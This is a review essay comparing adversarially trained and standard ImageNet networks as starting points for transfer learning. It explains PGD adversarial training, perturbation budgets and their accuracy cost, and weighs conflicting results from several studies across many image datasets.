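# Do adversarially robust pretrained models transfer better to new vision tasks?

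## Transfer learning, adversarial training and how the two are combined

Transfer learning means adapting a model trained for one task to another. In computer vision, the original task, or source task, is usually classifying photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. The new task, or target task, might be telling aircraft types apart, naming dishes of food or reading house numbers. Target datasets are often small. Oxford 102 Flowers, a common test case, has 2,040 training images, twenty for each kind of flower. A large network that starts from random weights usually fits those images but does not do well on new ones. A network already trained on ImageNet starts with useful filters for edges, textures and object parts.

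Adversarial training has a different purpose, which is to defend networks against adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a pig that an ImageNet network labels "airliner" after an invisible change. Adversarial training makes a network resist such changes up to a chosen size, but also makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

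Researchers combine the two by training a network adversarially on ImageNet and then adapting it to the target task with ordinary training on unattacked images. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020, as did Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). Both groups measured accuracy on unattacked images from the target task. Below, a "robust model" is a network pretrained with adversarial training, and a "standard model" is one pretrained without it.

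### Two ways to reuse a network

Most of these experiments use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The layers before the last one turn an image into 2,048 numbers, called its features. The last layer is linear. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum.

In fixed-feature transfer, one discards the last layer, freezes the rest and trains a new last layer for the target classes. With ten target classes that means fitting 20,490 numbers, while more than 23 million stay as ImageNet training left them. Accuracy then depends on whether a linear rule can separate the target classes using features that nobody designed for them, which makes this setting the more direct test of what pretraining produced. (Salman and colleagues did let one thing move. They froze the weights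 but not the batch statistics, the running averages with which the network rescales its internal signals.)

Full-network transfer replaces the last layer in the same way but then retrains every weight, using the pretrained network only as a starting point. This takes more computation and usually works better. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reached 78.16% accuracy with fixed features and 97.14% after full retraining. Retraining every weight can also reduce the differences between starting points, so the size of the gap between two pretrained models may depend on which transfer method is used.

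There are settings in between. Utrera and colleagues retrained the last layer together with the last zero, one, three or nine blocks of the network, and froze everything earlier. Each block has three convolutional layers.

### The two training objectives

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

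Here x is an image, y its correct label and D the distribution that the training images come from. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work has used:

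$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\Big]$$

For each image, adversarial training finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most, with the size of δ limited by the perturbation budget ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, keeping the original label. When ε = 0, this is standard training. With a larger ε, the loss must be low over a wider neighbourhood of every training image, so the network's output must depend less on what distinguishes an image from its neighbours.

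Two common measures of the size of δ are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss instead of descending it. For one image:

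1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Pass x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and propagate its gradient back to the input. The result g gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which a change would raise the loss.
3. Take a step of size α. Under the ℓ2 norm, add α·g/‖g‖₂ to δ. Under the ℓ∞ norm, add α·sign(g).
4. Project δ back into the budget if it has left. Under ℓ2, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂ when its length exceeds ε. Under ℓ∞, clip each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
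5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete, then update the weights using the loss at x + δ.

The two rules in step 3 differ because each gives the step that increases the loss most for its size under its own norm, assuming the loss is locally linear. Suppose an image had only two values and g were (0.3, −0.4). With α = 1, the ℓ2 step is (0.6, −0.8), which follows the gradient. The ℓ∞ step is (1, −1), because the ℓ∞ norm limits each value separately and both can change by the full α.

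Salman and colleagues used three steps of size 2ε/3. Together these could cover a distance of 2ε, enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move along it. Utrera and colleagues describe source models trained with twenty steps and give the step size as cε/K, where K is the number of steps and c is between 1.5 and 4. The three-step recipe fits this rule with c = 2.

The loss has many local maxima, so PGD might stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, so one run does about as well as another. Those images are small, however, and the runs continued until the loss levelled off, so three steps on an ImageNet photograph make a rougher search. Step 5 raises a second concern because it treats the worst perturbation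 as fixed while the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Real networks satisfy neither condition, so the support for them is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

Cutting the search to a single step can leave a network with almost no robustness to stronger attacks. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against a plain one-step attack. It classified about 70% of images correctly under that attack but only 0.01% under a ten-step one. Because of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, two "robust" models with the same nominal ε may differ greatly in actual robustness.

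### What a budget of 3 means in pixels

Most of the transfer experiments state ε in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A 224×224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. If a perturbation changes each value by the same amount c, its ℓ2 norm is c times the square root of 150,528, or about 388c. An ε of 3 therefore allows a uniform change of roughly 0.008, which is about two of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. An ε of 0.01 allows a uniform change of about 0.000026, less than a hundredth of a grey level. That is too small to store in such a file, but training can still use it because the network computes with higher numerical precision.

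An attack can change some parts of an image more than others, and PGD makes larger changes where the gradient is steeper. A budget of 3 is enough to shift every value in a 32×32 patch by about 14 grey levels or, at the extreme, to turn three black pixels white, leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

An ℓ∞ budget instead limits how far each value may move. At 4/255, every value may move by up to four grey levels at once, and the longest such perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. That is twice the ℓ2 budget of 3, yet the ℓ∞ budget rules out the three white pixels. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids, so one cannot use ε to rank models across norms. ℓ2 budgets are also not comparable between image sizes. A budget of 0.5 on a 32×32 CIFAR image permits a uniform change of 2.3 levels, more than a budget of 3 permits on a full-size ImageNet picture.

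### The price in computation and in accuracy

Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of standard training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes with standard training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step adversarial training, 6.9 times as long. By the K + 1 rule, Salman and colleagues' robust models took about four times the computation of their standard ones, and a twenty-step recipe takes about 21 times.

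Training time was once a serious obstacle to adversarial training on ImageNet. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) needed 92 hours on 64 GPUs to train a ResNet-50 with thirty-step attacks and a perturbation budget that varied by image. Shafahi and colleagues cut an ImageNet run to about two days on four GPUs by computing the pixel and weight gradients in the same backward pass. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) then cut training time to hours with one-step attacks from a random starting point. The random start does not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting, though. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, it did so on one CIFAR-10 network but not on a wider one. Multi-step training is still used, but it takes enough compute that the ImageNet experiments in *Generalist++* (2025) use three steps instead of ten.

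In transfer learning, only whoever does the pretraining bears the expense of adversarial training. Utrera and colleagues note that robust ImageNet models are free to download and that adapting one costs the same as adapting a standard model. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical study of far simpler models, notes that a large developer could recoup the expense through licensing. It also finds that adversarial pretraining can lower accuracy on unattacked inputs even with unlimited data.

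For photographs, the best record of that loss is the series of ResNet-50 models that Salman and colleagues trained on ImageNet, identical except for ε:

| ℓ2 budget ε | Uniform change, in grey levels | ImageNet accuracy | Difference from standard, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0 | 75.80% | – |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 75.68% | −0.12 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 75.76% | −0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 75.59% | −0.21 |
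| 0.1 | 0.07 | 74.78% | −1.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 74.14% | −1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 73.16% | −2.64 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 70.43% | −5.37 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 62.83% | −12.97 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 56.13% | −19.67 |

For ε up to 0.05, the loss in ImageNet accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance variation, and at 0.25 it is still under two percentage points. By ε = 3, the network misclassifies 37% of ImageNet images, compared with 24% for the standard network. The accuracy of the ℓ∞ models also falls, from 73.73% at a budget of 0.5/255 to 54.53% at 8/255. The term "robust model" therefore covers networks ranging from almost indistinguishable from a standard one to much worse at the task they were trained on.

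The perturbation budget alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses through adversarial training. The ResNet-50 that Utrera and colleagues used also had an ℓ2 budget of 3, but its accuracy was 57.90%, almost five points below that of its counterpart in the table. The two groups' standard models were within half a point of each other. The groups used different numbers of attack steps, and other details of training may have differed too.

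Later methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 published robust ImageNet models, all evaluated at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with standard models of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

### Which model should one reuse?

Salman and colleagues report that adversarially robust models matched or beat standard ones on a suite of 12 target datasets, so the model with higher ImageNet accuracy may not be the better one to reuse. Among standard models, higher source accuracy tends to go with higher transfer accuracy. Someone with a few thousand labelled images would therefore ordinarily choose a standard ResNet-50 with 75.80% ImageNet accuracy over a robust one with 62.83%.

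A fair test uses the same architecture and training recipe for the robust and standard models. If the robust network is also wider or deeper, for example, its results show little about the effect of robustness. Salman and colleagues trained all their ImageNet models from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the dataset) with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. In Bunzel's comparison, one of the 30 robust models scored 0.39 points higher than its standard counterpart, but the standard accuracies came from published weights trained with an older recipe, so the lead may be due more to the recipe than to adversarial training. Even with an identical recipe, the robust model uses several times as much computation in training. This hardly matters to someone downloading weights, but a laboratory about to pretrain its own model would also want to know how well standard training could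 do with that much computation.

Both models should also get the same tuning effort on the target task, because a learning rate that suits one set of features may not suit the other. Salman and colleagues tried the same two starting learning rates, 0.01 and 0.001, for each model.

Choosing ε fairly is harder, because the best of nine robust models has an advantage over a single standard model from luck alone. If all ten were equally good and their measured accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the top robust model would on average score about 0.45 points above the standard model, which is as large as some of the differences at issue in full-network transfer. Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing ε with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. This removes the luck of a particular adaptation run, but not that of a particular pretrained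 network or set of test images, which stay the same when the seed changes. The stricter procedure is to choose ε on a held-out part of the target training data and use the test images only once, after the choice.

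## The case that ImageNet accuracy decides how well a model transfers

Computer vision researchers long compared networks by their ImageNet accuracy and assumed that the most accurate one would also transfer best. To tell ImageNet's 1,000 categories apart, a network needs features that capture shapes, parts and materials, and a network that makes fewer mistakes has presumably captured them better. On this view, a robust model that has given up 13 points of ImageNet accuracy is a poor starting point for anything except defence against adversarial attacks. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) noted in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that nobody had tested the assumption systematically, so they set out to test it.

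### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" compares 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the same settings, from small ones designed for phones to one with 85 million parameters. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The paper then adapts each network to 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures, scenes and everyday objects, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

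For fixed-feature transfer, they fitted a logistic regression to the features and used held-out images to choose among 45 regularisation strengths. For full-network transfer, they trained the whole network for 20,000 steps and searched a grid of learning rates and weight decays for each network and dataset.

Each accuracy p was converted to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), before averaging over datasets, because a one-point gain means more at 98% accuracy than at 50%. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and so does going from 90% to 93.1%. On this scale, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy across 16 networks was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 after full retraining. The correlation was only 0.55 when the same architectures were trained on the target data from random weights, which suggests that the pretrained features matter as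 well as the architecture.

Retraining a good ImageNet network could compete with more specialised methods. Kornblith and colleagues matched or beat the best published results on half of the datasets this way. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, their best ImageNet network beat the best single network that others had pretrained on Places, another scene dataset.

However, the correlation of 0.99 depends on training all the networks the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available weights instead, the fixed-feature correlation fell to 0.37, which was not statistically significant. They traced the difference to four choices in the ImageNet training recipe, including label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, and dropout, which switches off random features during training. Together the four choices changed ImageNet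 accuracy by less than one point, but they changed fixed-feature transfer about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. After full retraining, the four choices had much less effect.

Adversarial training also changes the training recipe but not the architecture, so the result for public weights is more relevant to it than the 0.99 correlation. The robust models also fall outside the range of ImageNet accuracy the study covered. For example, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 is almost nine points less accurate on ImageNet than the weakest of the 16 networks.

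### The patterns that adversarial training removes

A separate argument suggests that the accuracy lost on ImageNet will also be missing on the target task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) divide the patterns that predict an image's label into robust features, which still predict the label after a small perturbation, and non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. To show that non-robust features are real, they altered images slightly until a network mistook each one for another class, labeled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary test images well. The invisible changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images and predict their labels.

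Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show why removing such patterns lowers accuracy. In a version with illustrative numbers, the label y is +1 or −1. The first input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 10,000 inputs each come from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1.

- **Standard training.** Any one of the 10,000 weak inputs is barely better than a coin toss. Their average, however, has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y about 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will use that average.
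- **Attack.** An attacker who may shift every input by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The accuracy of the standard classifier drops to about 0.1%. The first input hardly changes.
- **Adversarial training.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the best strategy is to ignore the weak inputs and rely on the first one. The classifier is then right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

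The robust classifier loses five points because it no longer uses some information that predicts the label. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how real networks tolerate a lot of random noise but fail under tiny perturbations chosen to fool them. The model behaves the same way because random shifts largely cancel out in the average, while the attacker's shifts all push the average in the same direction.

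Among standard ImageNet models, too, the more accurate ones tend to be easier to fool. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 of them and fitted a curve relating accuracy to the size of the perturbation needed to fool each one. On their ℓ∞ curve, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the perturbation needed at 60%. They suggest that a network more sensitive to the differences between dog species will be more accurate, but that smaller changes may then mislead it. If so, robust models should do worst on target tasks with many similar classes. Salman and colleagues' models do lose accuracy on several such datasets at large perturbation budgets.

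The weak point of the argument is its assumption that what helps on ImageNet also helps on another task. Suppose that in the simple model the 10,000 weak inputs are unrelated to the target task's labels. A robust model then loses nothing by ignoring them, and may transfer better, because a new last layer trained on few examples can fit chance correlations between those inputs and the labels. If the weak inputs do predict the new labels, the standard model keeps its advantage.

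ImageNet features are little help on some real datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found that pretraining barely improved their best network on Stanford Cars (93.3% with it, 92.7% without) or FGVC Aircraft (89.0% and 88.8%). ImageNet has more car pictures than Stanford Cars but sorts them into only ten classes, while Stanford Cars has 196, divided by make, model and year. Non-robust features may also not be very general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that they work well for networks trained with labels but poorly for networks trained without them, for example by contrastive learning.

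### A robust model that transferred worse

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) compared robust and standard source models. They mainly studied whether robustness carries over to a new task, but they also measured accuracy on unattacked images, and the standard source model was more accurate each time.

One of their experiments bears on whether brittle patterns stay useful for new classes. They split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, into two halves and pretrained a standard and a robust network on one half, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for the robust one. They then froze each network and trained a new last layer on ordinary images. On the classes used for pretraining, the standard network reached 80.20% accuracy and the robust one 64.96%, a gap of 15.2 points. On the other 50 classes, they reached 71.44% and 58.48%,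 a gap of 13.0 points. Most of the robust network's disadvantage carried over to the new classes, as the argument from non-robust features predicts. But both halves come from the same collection of tiny images, so the same brittle patterns are more likely to recur.

ImageNet is a harder source for this test because its photographs differ more from CIFAR's. Shafahi and colleagues used the low-compute method from *Adversarial Training for Free!* to train a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 5/255, which reached 59.05% accuracy on ImageNet. They then enlarged the CIFAR images to 224×224 pixels and retrained only the last layer. The robust model scored 88.33% on CIFAR-10 and 68.88% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.49% and 72.84% for a standard ResNet-50.

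These losses of 2.2 and 4.0 points are evidence against robust pretraining, but they are much smaller than we would expect from the robust model's ImageNet accuracy. In the fixed-feature results of Kornblith and colleagues, MobileNet v2 was 5.3 points below ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 3.2 points below on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points below on CIFAR-100. The robust model was about 17 points below a typical standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, yet it lost less than MobileNet v2 on both CIFAR datasets.

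### Does the choice of norm explain the conflict?

Utrera and colleagues acknowledge that this result seems to contradict theirs, but reply that a robust model transfers better than a standard one when its pretraining uses an ℓ2 budget of 3. They also retrained three blocks of the network along with the last layer, so the two studies differ in more than the norm. Salman and colleagues came closer to repeating the original test by using a ResNet-50 and ℓ∞ budgets and retraining only the last layer. The table lists these results alongside those for the standard ResNet-50 of Kornblith and colleagues. All figures are accuracies on unattacked images, using the full CIFAR training sets.

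| Study | Retrained | Robust model's budget | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-100: standard | CIFAR-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Last layer | ℓ∞, 5/255 | 90.49% | 88.33% | 72.84% | 68.88% |
| Salman and colleagues | Last layer | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.16% | 93.35% | 55.57% | 77.17% |
| Salman and colleagues | Last layer | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 78.16% | 93.68% | 55.57% | 76.70% |
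| Utrera and colleagues | Last layer and three blocks | ℓ2, 3 | 95.36% | 95.86% | 78.49% | 79.24% |
| Utrera and colleagues | Last layer and three blocks | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 95.36% | 95.60% | 78.49% | 79.51% |
| Utrera and colleagues | Last layer and three blocks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.36% | 94.58% | 78.49% | 76.06% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Last layer | – | 91.8% | – | 76.0% | – |

The norm alone cannot explain the reversal, because Utrera and colleagues also had an ℓ∞ model, with a budget of 4/255, that beat the standard one on both datasets. The evidence on whether 5/255 was too large a budget is mixed. Their 8/255 model lost on both datasets, but in tests by Salman and colleagues, even an 8/255 model easily beat the standard one with only the last layer retrained. The leads that Utrera and colleagues found on the full datasets are under 1.1 points and come from a single run per model, although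 with only 3,200 target images their ℓ2 model led by 3.8 and 5.5 points.

The results in the table differ most for the standard model. With fixed features on CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' model scored more than 12 points lower than Shafahi and colleagues' and almost 14 points lower than Kornblith and colleagues'. On CIFAR-100, it scored 17 to 20 points lower. A standard ResNet-50 can evidently do much better on these datasets than it did in Salman and colleagues' test. One possible cause is that they left the batch statistics unfrozen, but they report no run with the statistics frozen.

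If the robust 4/255 model of Salman and colleagues were compared with the standard scores from Kornblith and colleagues, it would still lead, but by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 instead of 15, and by 1.2 on CIFAR-100 instead of 22. Shafahi and colleagues used a weaker robust model, which was 4.8 points less accurate than this one on ImageNet and 5 to 8 points less accurate on CIFAR. That may partly explain their result, while a weak standard model explains much of the opposite result.

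The same concern applies beyond CIFAR. The two larger studies share nine other datasets, and on eight of them the standard ResNet-50 of Kornblith and colleagues had higher fixed-feature accuracy than the best robust model of any width that Salman and colleagues tried. On Aircraft, for instance, the standard model reached 58.5% and the best robust model 44.24%. The size of the robust advantage with fixed features is therefore uncertain. These results don't show that standard features are better, because the ImageNet recipes and some of the data splits differ, and a better-fitted last layer would probably help robust models too. Measuring the advantage reliably would require training a standard and a robust network with the same ImageNet recipe and adapting both with the careful tuning that Kornblith and colleagues used.

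### Medical, satellite and texture images

If robust models miss fine detail, the weakness will probably show on specialised images, where two classes may differ only in a faint shadow on an X-ray or the grain of a surface.

Results on textures provide some direct evidence. On the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 classes such as "striped" and "bubbly", Salman and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 reached 68.14% with fixed features, and their robust one with an ℓ2 budget of 3 reached 59.59%. But the gap depends on the budget. When they chose the best budget and width, the robust and standard models tied at about 70%.

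*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) has the closest test for satellite images. It compares 40 pretrained backbones on six small datasets, five of everyday photographs and one, Land-Use, of satellite images. The study retrained each backbone in three ways with each of two losses, and tuned each combination separately. But both losses were designed to make the final model robust, so the results do not show which backbone would be more accurate after ordinary training.

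*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* studies networks trained adversarially on chest X-rays, so it does not test how well robust ImageNet models adapt to X-rays. The researchers used a large training set and normalised ordinary and attacked images separately, and they found no significant difference in diagnostic performance from standard training. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. They attribute the losses other groups found to using a single normalisation for both kinds of image. Adversarial training therefore need not destroy the detail a diagnosis depends on, at least when the network can learn that detail from the X-rays, which a robust ImageNet backbone with frozen features cannot do.

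## The case that robust pretraining gives better features

Adversarial training stops a network from using some patterns that help it on ImageNet. The effect on another task depends on what the network learns instead. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) expect the new patterns to be more general, because people do not rely on the discarded ones.

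Standard networks can assign nearly the same features to images that look different to people. Researchers showed this by taking two photographs of different things and adjusting the first by gradient descent until its features in a standard network nearly matched those of the second. The adjusted photograph looked almost unchanged to a person. A new last layer would have trouble telling these two images apart on any task, because it would receive almost the same numbers for both. With a robust network, the same procedure turned the first photograph into something that resembled the second.

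Engstrom and colleagues therefore treat adversarial training as a prior, a restriction that designers place on what a network can learn. Convolutional layers, an older example, build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Adversarial training builds in the assumption that a tiny perturbation does not change what the picture shows. People ignore such perturbations too, so the restriction should push a network towards features more like those people use.

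Evidence that robust pretraining gives better features includes visualisations of single features and images reconstructed from a robust network's features, some of them from classes absent from its training data. These pictures motivate the hypothesis that robust models transfer better, but they cannot settle it, because a feature may look sensible to a person and still be too coarse to separate two types of aircraft.

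### Forty networks on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring transfer accuracy. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 that were two and four times as wide. For each architecture, they compared one standard network with nine robust ones, whose ℓ2 budgets ranged from 0.01 to 5. Eleven of their 12 target datasets also appear in Kornblith and colleagues' study. The twelfth is Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects.

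Each adaptation run made 150 passes through the target images, and the reported accuracies are averages over ten runs with different random seeds. For five datasets with classes of unequal size, accuracy was averaged over classes instead of images, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. The table compares the best standard network with the best robust network for each dataset.

| Target dataset | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Difference, in points | Full network: standard | Full network: robust | Difference, in points |
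|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | +21.08 | 86.20% | 89.22% | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | +14.21 | 97.72% | 98.70% | +0.98 |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | +6.81 | 91.37% | 91.37% | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | +5.72 | 86.19% | 86.26% | +0.07 |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | +3.59 | 88.61% | 89.10% | +0.49 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | +2.78 | 63.90% | 64.97% | +1.07 |
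| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | +2.53 | 94.85% | 95.67% | +0.82 |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | +2.35 | 75.90% | 76.41% | +0.51 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | +2.29 | 86.54% | 87.92% | +1.38 |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | +0.22 | 97.13% | 96.94% | −0.19 |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | +0.16 | 94.43% | 94.36% | −0.07 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | +0.06 | 76.11% | 77.05% | +0.94 |

With fixed features, robust models beat standard ones on all 12 datasets, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain. Without them, the average lead drops from 5.2 points to 2.7. Part of the lead probably comes from low scores for the standard models, since Kornblith and colleagues got much higher fixed-feature accuracy from a standard ResNet-50 on most of these datasets.

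After full retraining, the robust model's average lead is only 0.75 points. Salman and colleagues checked each difference with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variance. The robust model was significantly better on eight datasets at the 95% level, and the test was inconclusive on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. The standard model was not significantly better on any dataset.

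When accuracy is already high, a small gain in points can remove a large share of the errors. In the work of Salman and colleagues, the robust model reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 2.28% to 1.30%, which means 43% fewer mistakes. It also made 22% fewer mistakes on CIFAR-100 and 10% fewer on Caltech-256. One referee for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, called the improvement marginal, which is fair for the full-network results on five datasets, where the robust model gained less than half a point or lost slightly.

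### Thirty-six candidates against four

For each dataset, Salman and colleagues searched for the best architecture and training settings and, for the robust models, the best ε. They then reran the best configurations with new seeds, and every score in the table comes from those reruns.

New seeds cannot remove luck in pretraining, and there were 36 robust pretrained networks but only four standard ones. If all 40 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best robust network would still beat the best standard one by about a third of a point on average.

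The t-test does not correct for this, because it only accounts for run-to-run variation in the results of the two chosen networks. On DTD, the robust network's lead of 0.94 points after full retraining is significant under this test, but it amounts to only about 18 of the 1,880 test images.

Scores may also vary by more than 0.3 points by chance. With fixed features on DTD, the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.01 reached 70.21%, and the one with a budget of 0.03 reached 67.52%. Both budgets are tiny, so the 2.7-point gap is probably mostly noise.

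Luck can't plausibly explain a lead of 21 points on CIFAR-100, or of three points after full retraining. The leads of around half a point on Food and Birdsnap are less secure. A fairer comparison would use 36 standard networks as well as 36 robust ones, for instance by varying the seed and the training recipe. Architecture also complicates the comparison, because the widest network was the best robust model on every dataset when the features were fixed.

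Another referee asked how to choose the robustness level for a new dataset. Salman and colleagues found that the best level, ε, varied widely between datasets, so someone who downloads a single robust model instead of searching over several cannot count on the gains in the table.

### Results from other groups

In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They used this budget for every target dataset instead of searching for the best one, and retrained only the last layer and the normalisation layer before it. Only the adaptation was independent of Salman and colleagues' work, because the robust ImageNet weights came from Ilyas and colleagues, whose group overlaps with theirs.

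In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pretrained their own ResNet-18 networks, following Salman and colleagues' recipe and retraining only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, robust models again transferred better, whether the source was all of ImageNet or a random tenth of it. They then tested five more datasets, using the tenth and a fixed budget of 1. The table shows their results in the ResNet-18 rows and Terzi and colleagues' results in the ResNet-50 rows.

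| Pretrained network | Target dataset | Standard | Robust | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 62.6% | +11.6 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10 | 73.0% | 82.8% | +9.8 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | Flowers | 60.7% | 66.9% | +6.2 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | Pets | 43.2% | 47.9% | +4.7 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | Aircraft | 17.3% | 21.2% | +3.9 |
| ResNet-18, ε = 1 | Food | 33.7% | 35.8% | +2.1 |
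| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | SVHN (house numbers) | 50.46% | 76.90% | +26.4 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | CIFAR-10 | 84.72% | 93.78% | +9.1 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | MNIST | 93.91% | 98.03% | +4.1 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.38% | 90.09% | +3.7 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Flowers | 95.48% | 93.15% | −2.3 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Cars | 50.12% | 40.47% | −9.7 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Indoor scenes | 72.84% | 63.06% | −9.8 |
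| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Birds | 53.58% | 35.91% | −17.7 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 3 | Dogs | 88.39% | 66.25% | −22.1 |

Robust features do better on CIFAR-10 in both studies, by nine or ten points, but the Flowers results conflict. Deng and colleagues shrank every target image to 32×32 pixels and then enlarged it, which removes fine detail and favours robust models. In Salman and colleagues' results for the same architecture and budget, shrinking the Pets images moved robust models from six points behind to 17 points ahead. The uniform gains in the ResNet-18 rows therefore come from a setting that suits robust models.

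Deng and colleagues also tested whether the advantage would disappear with more source data. They used a standard network to predict labels for the other nine tenths of ImageNet and added those images to the pretraining set. Both kinds of model improved, and the robust one still did better, with 87.8% against 78.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.6% against 49.0% on Pets.

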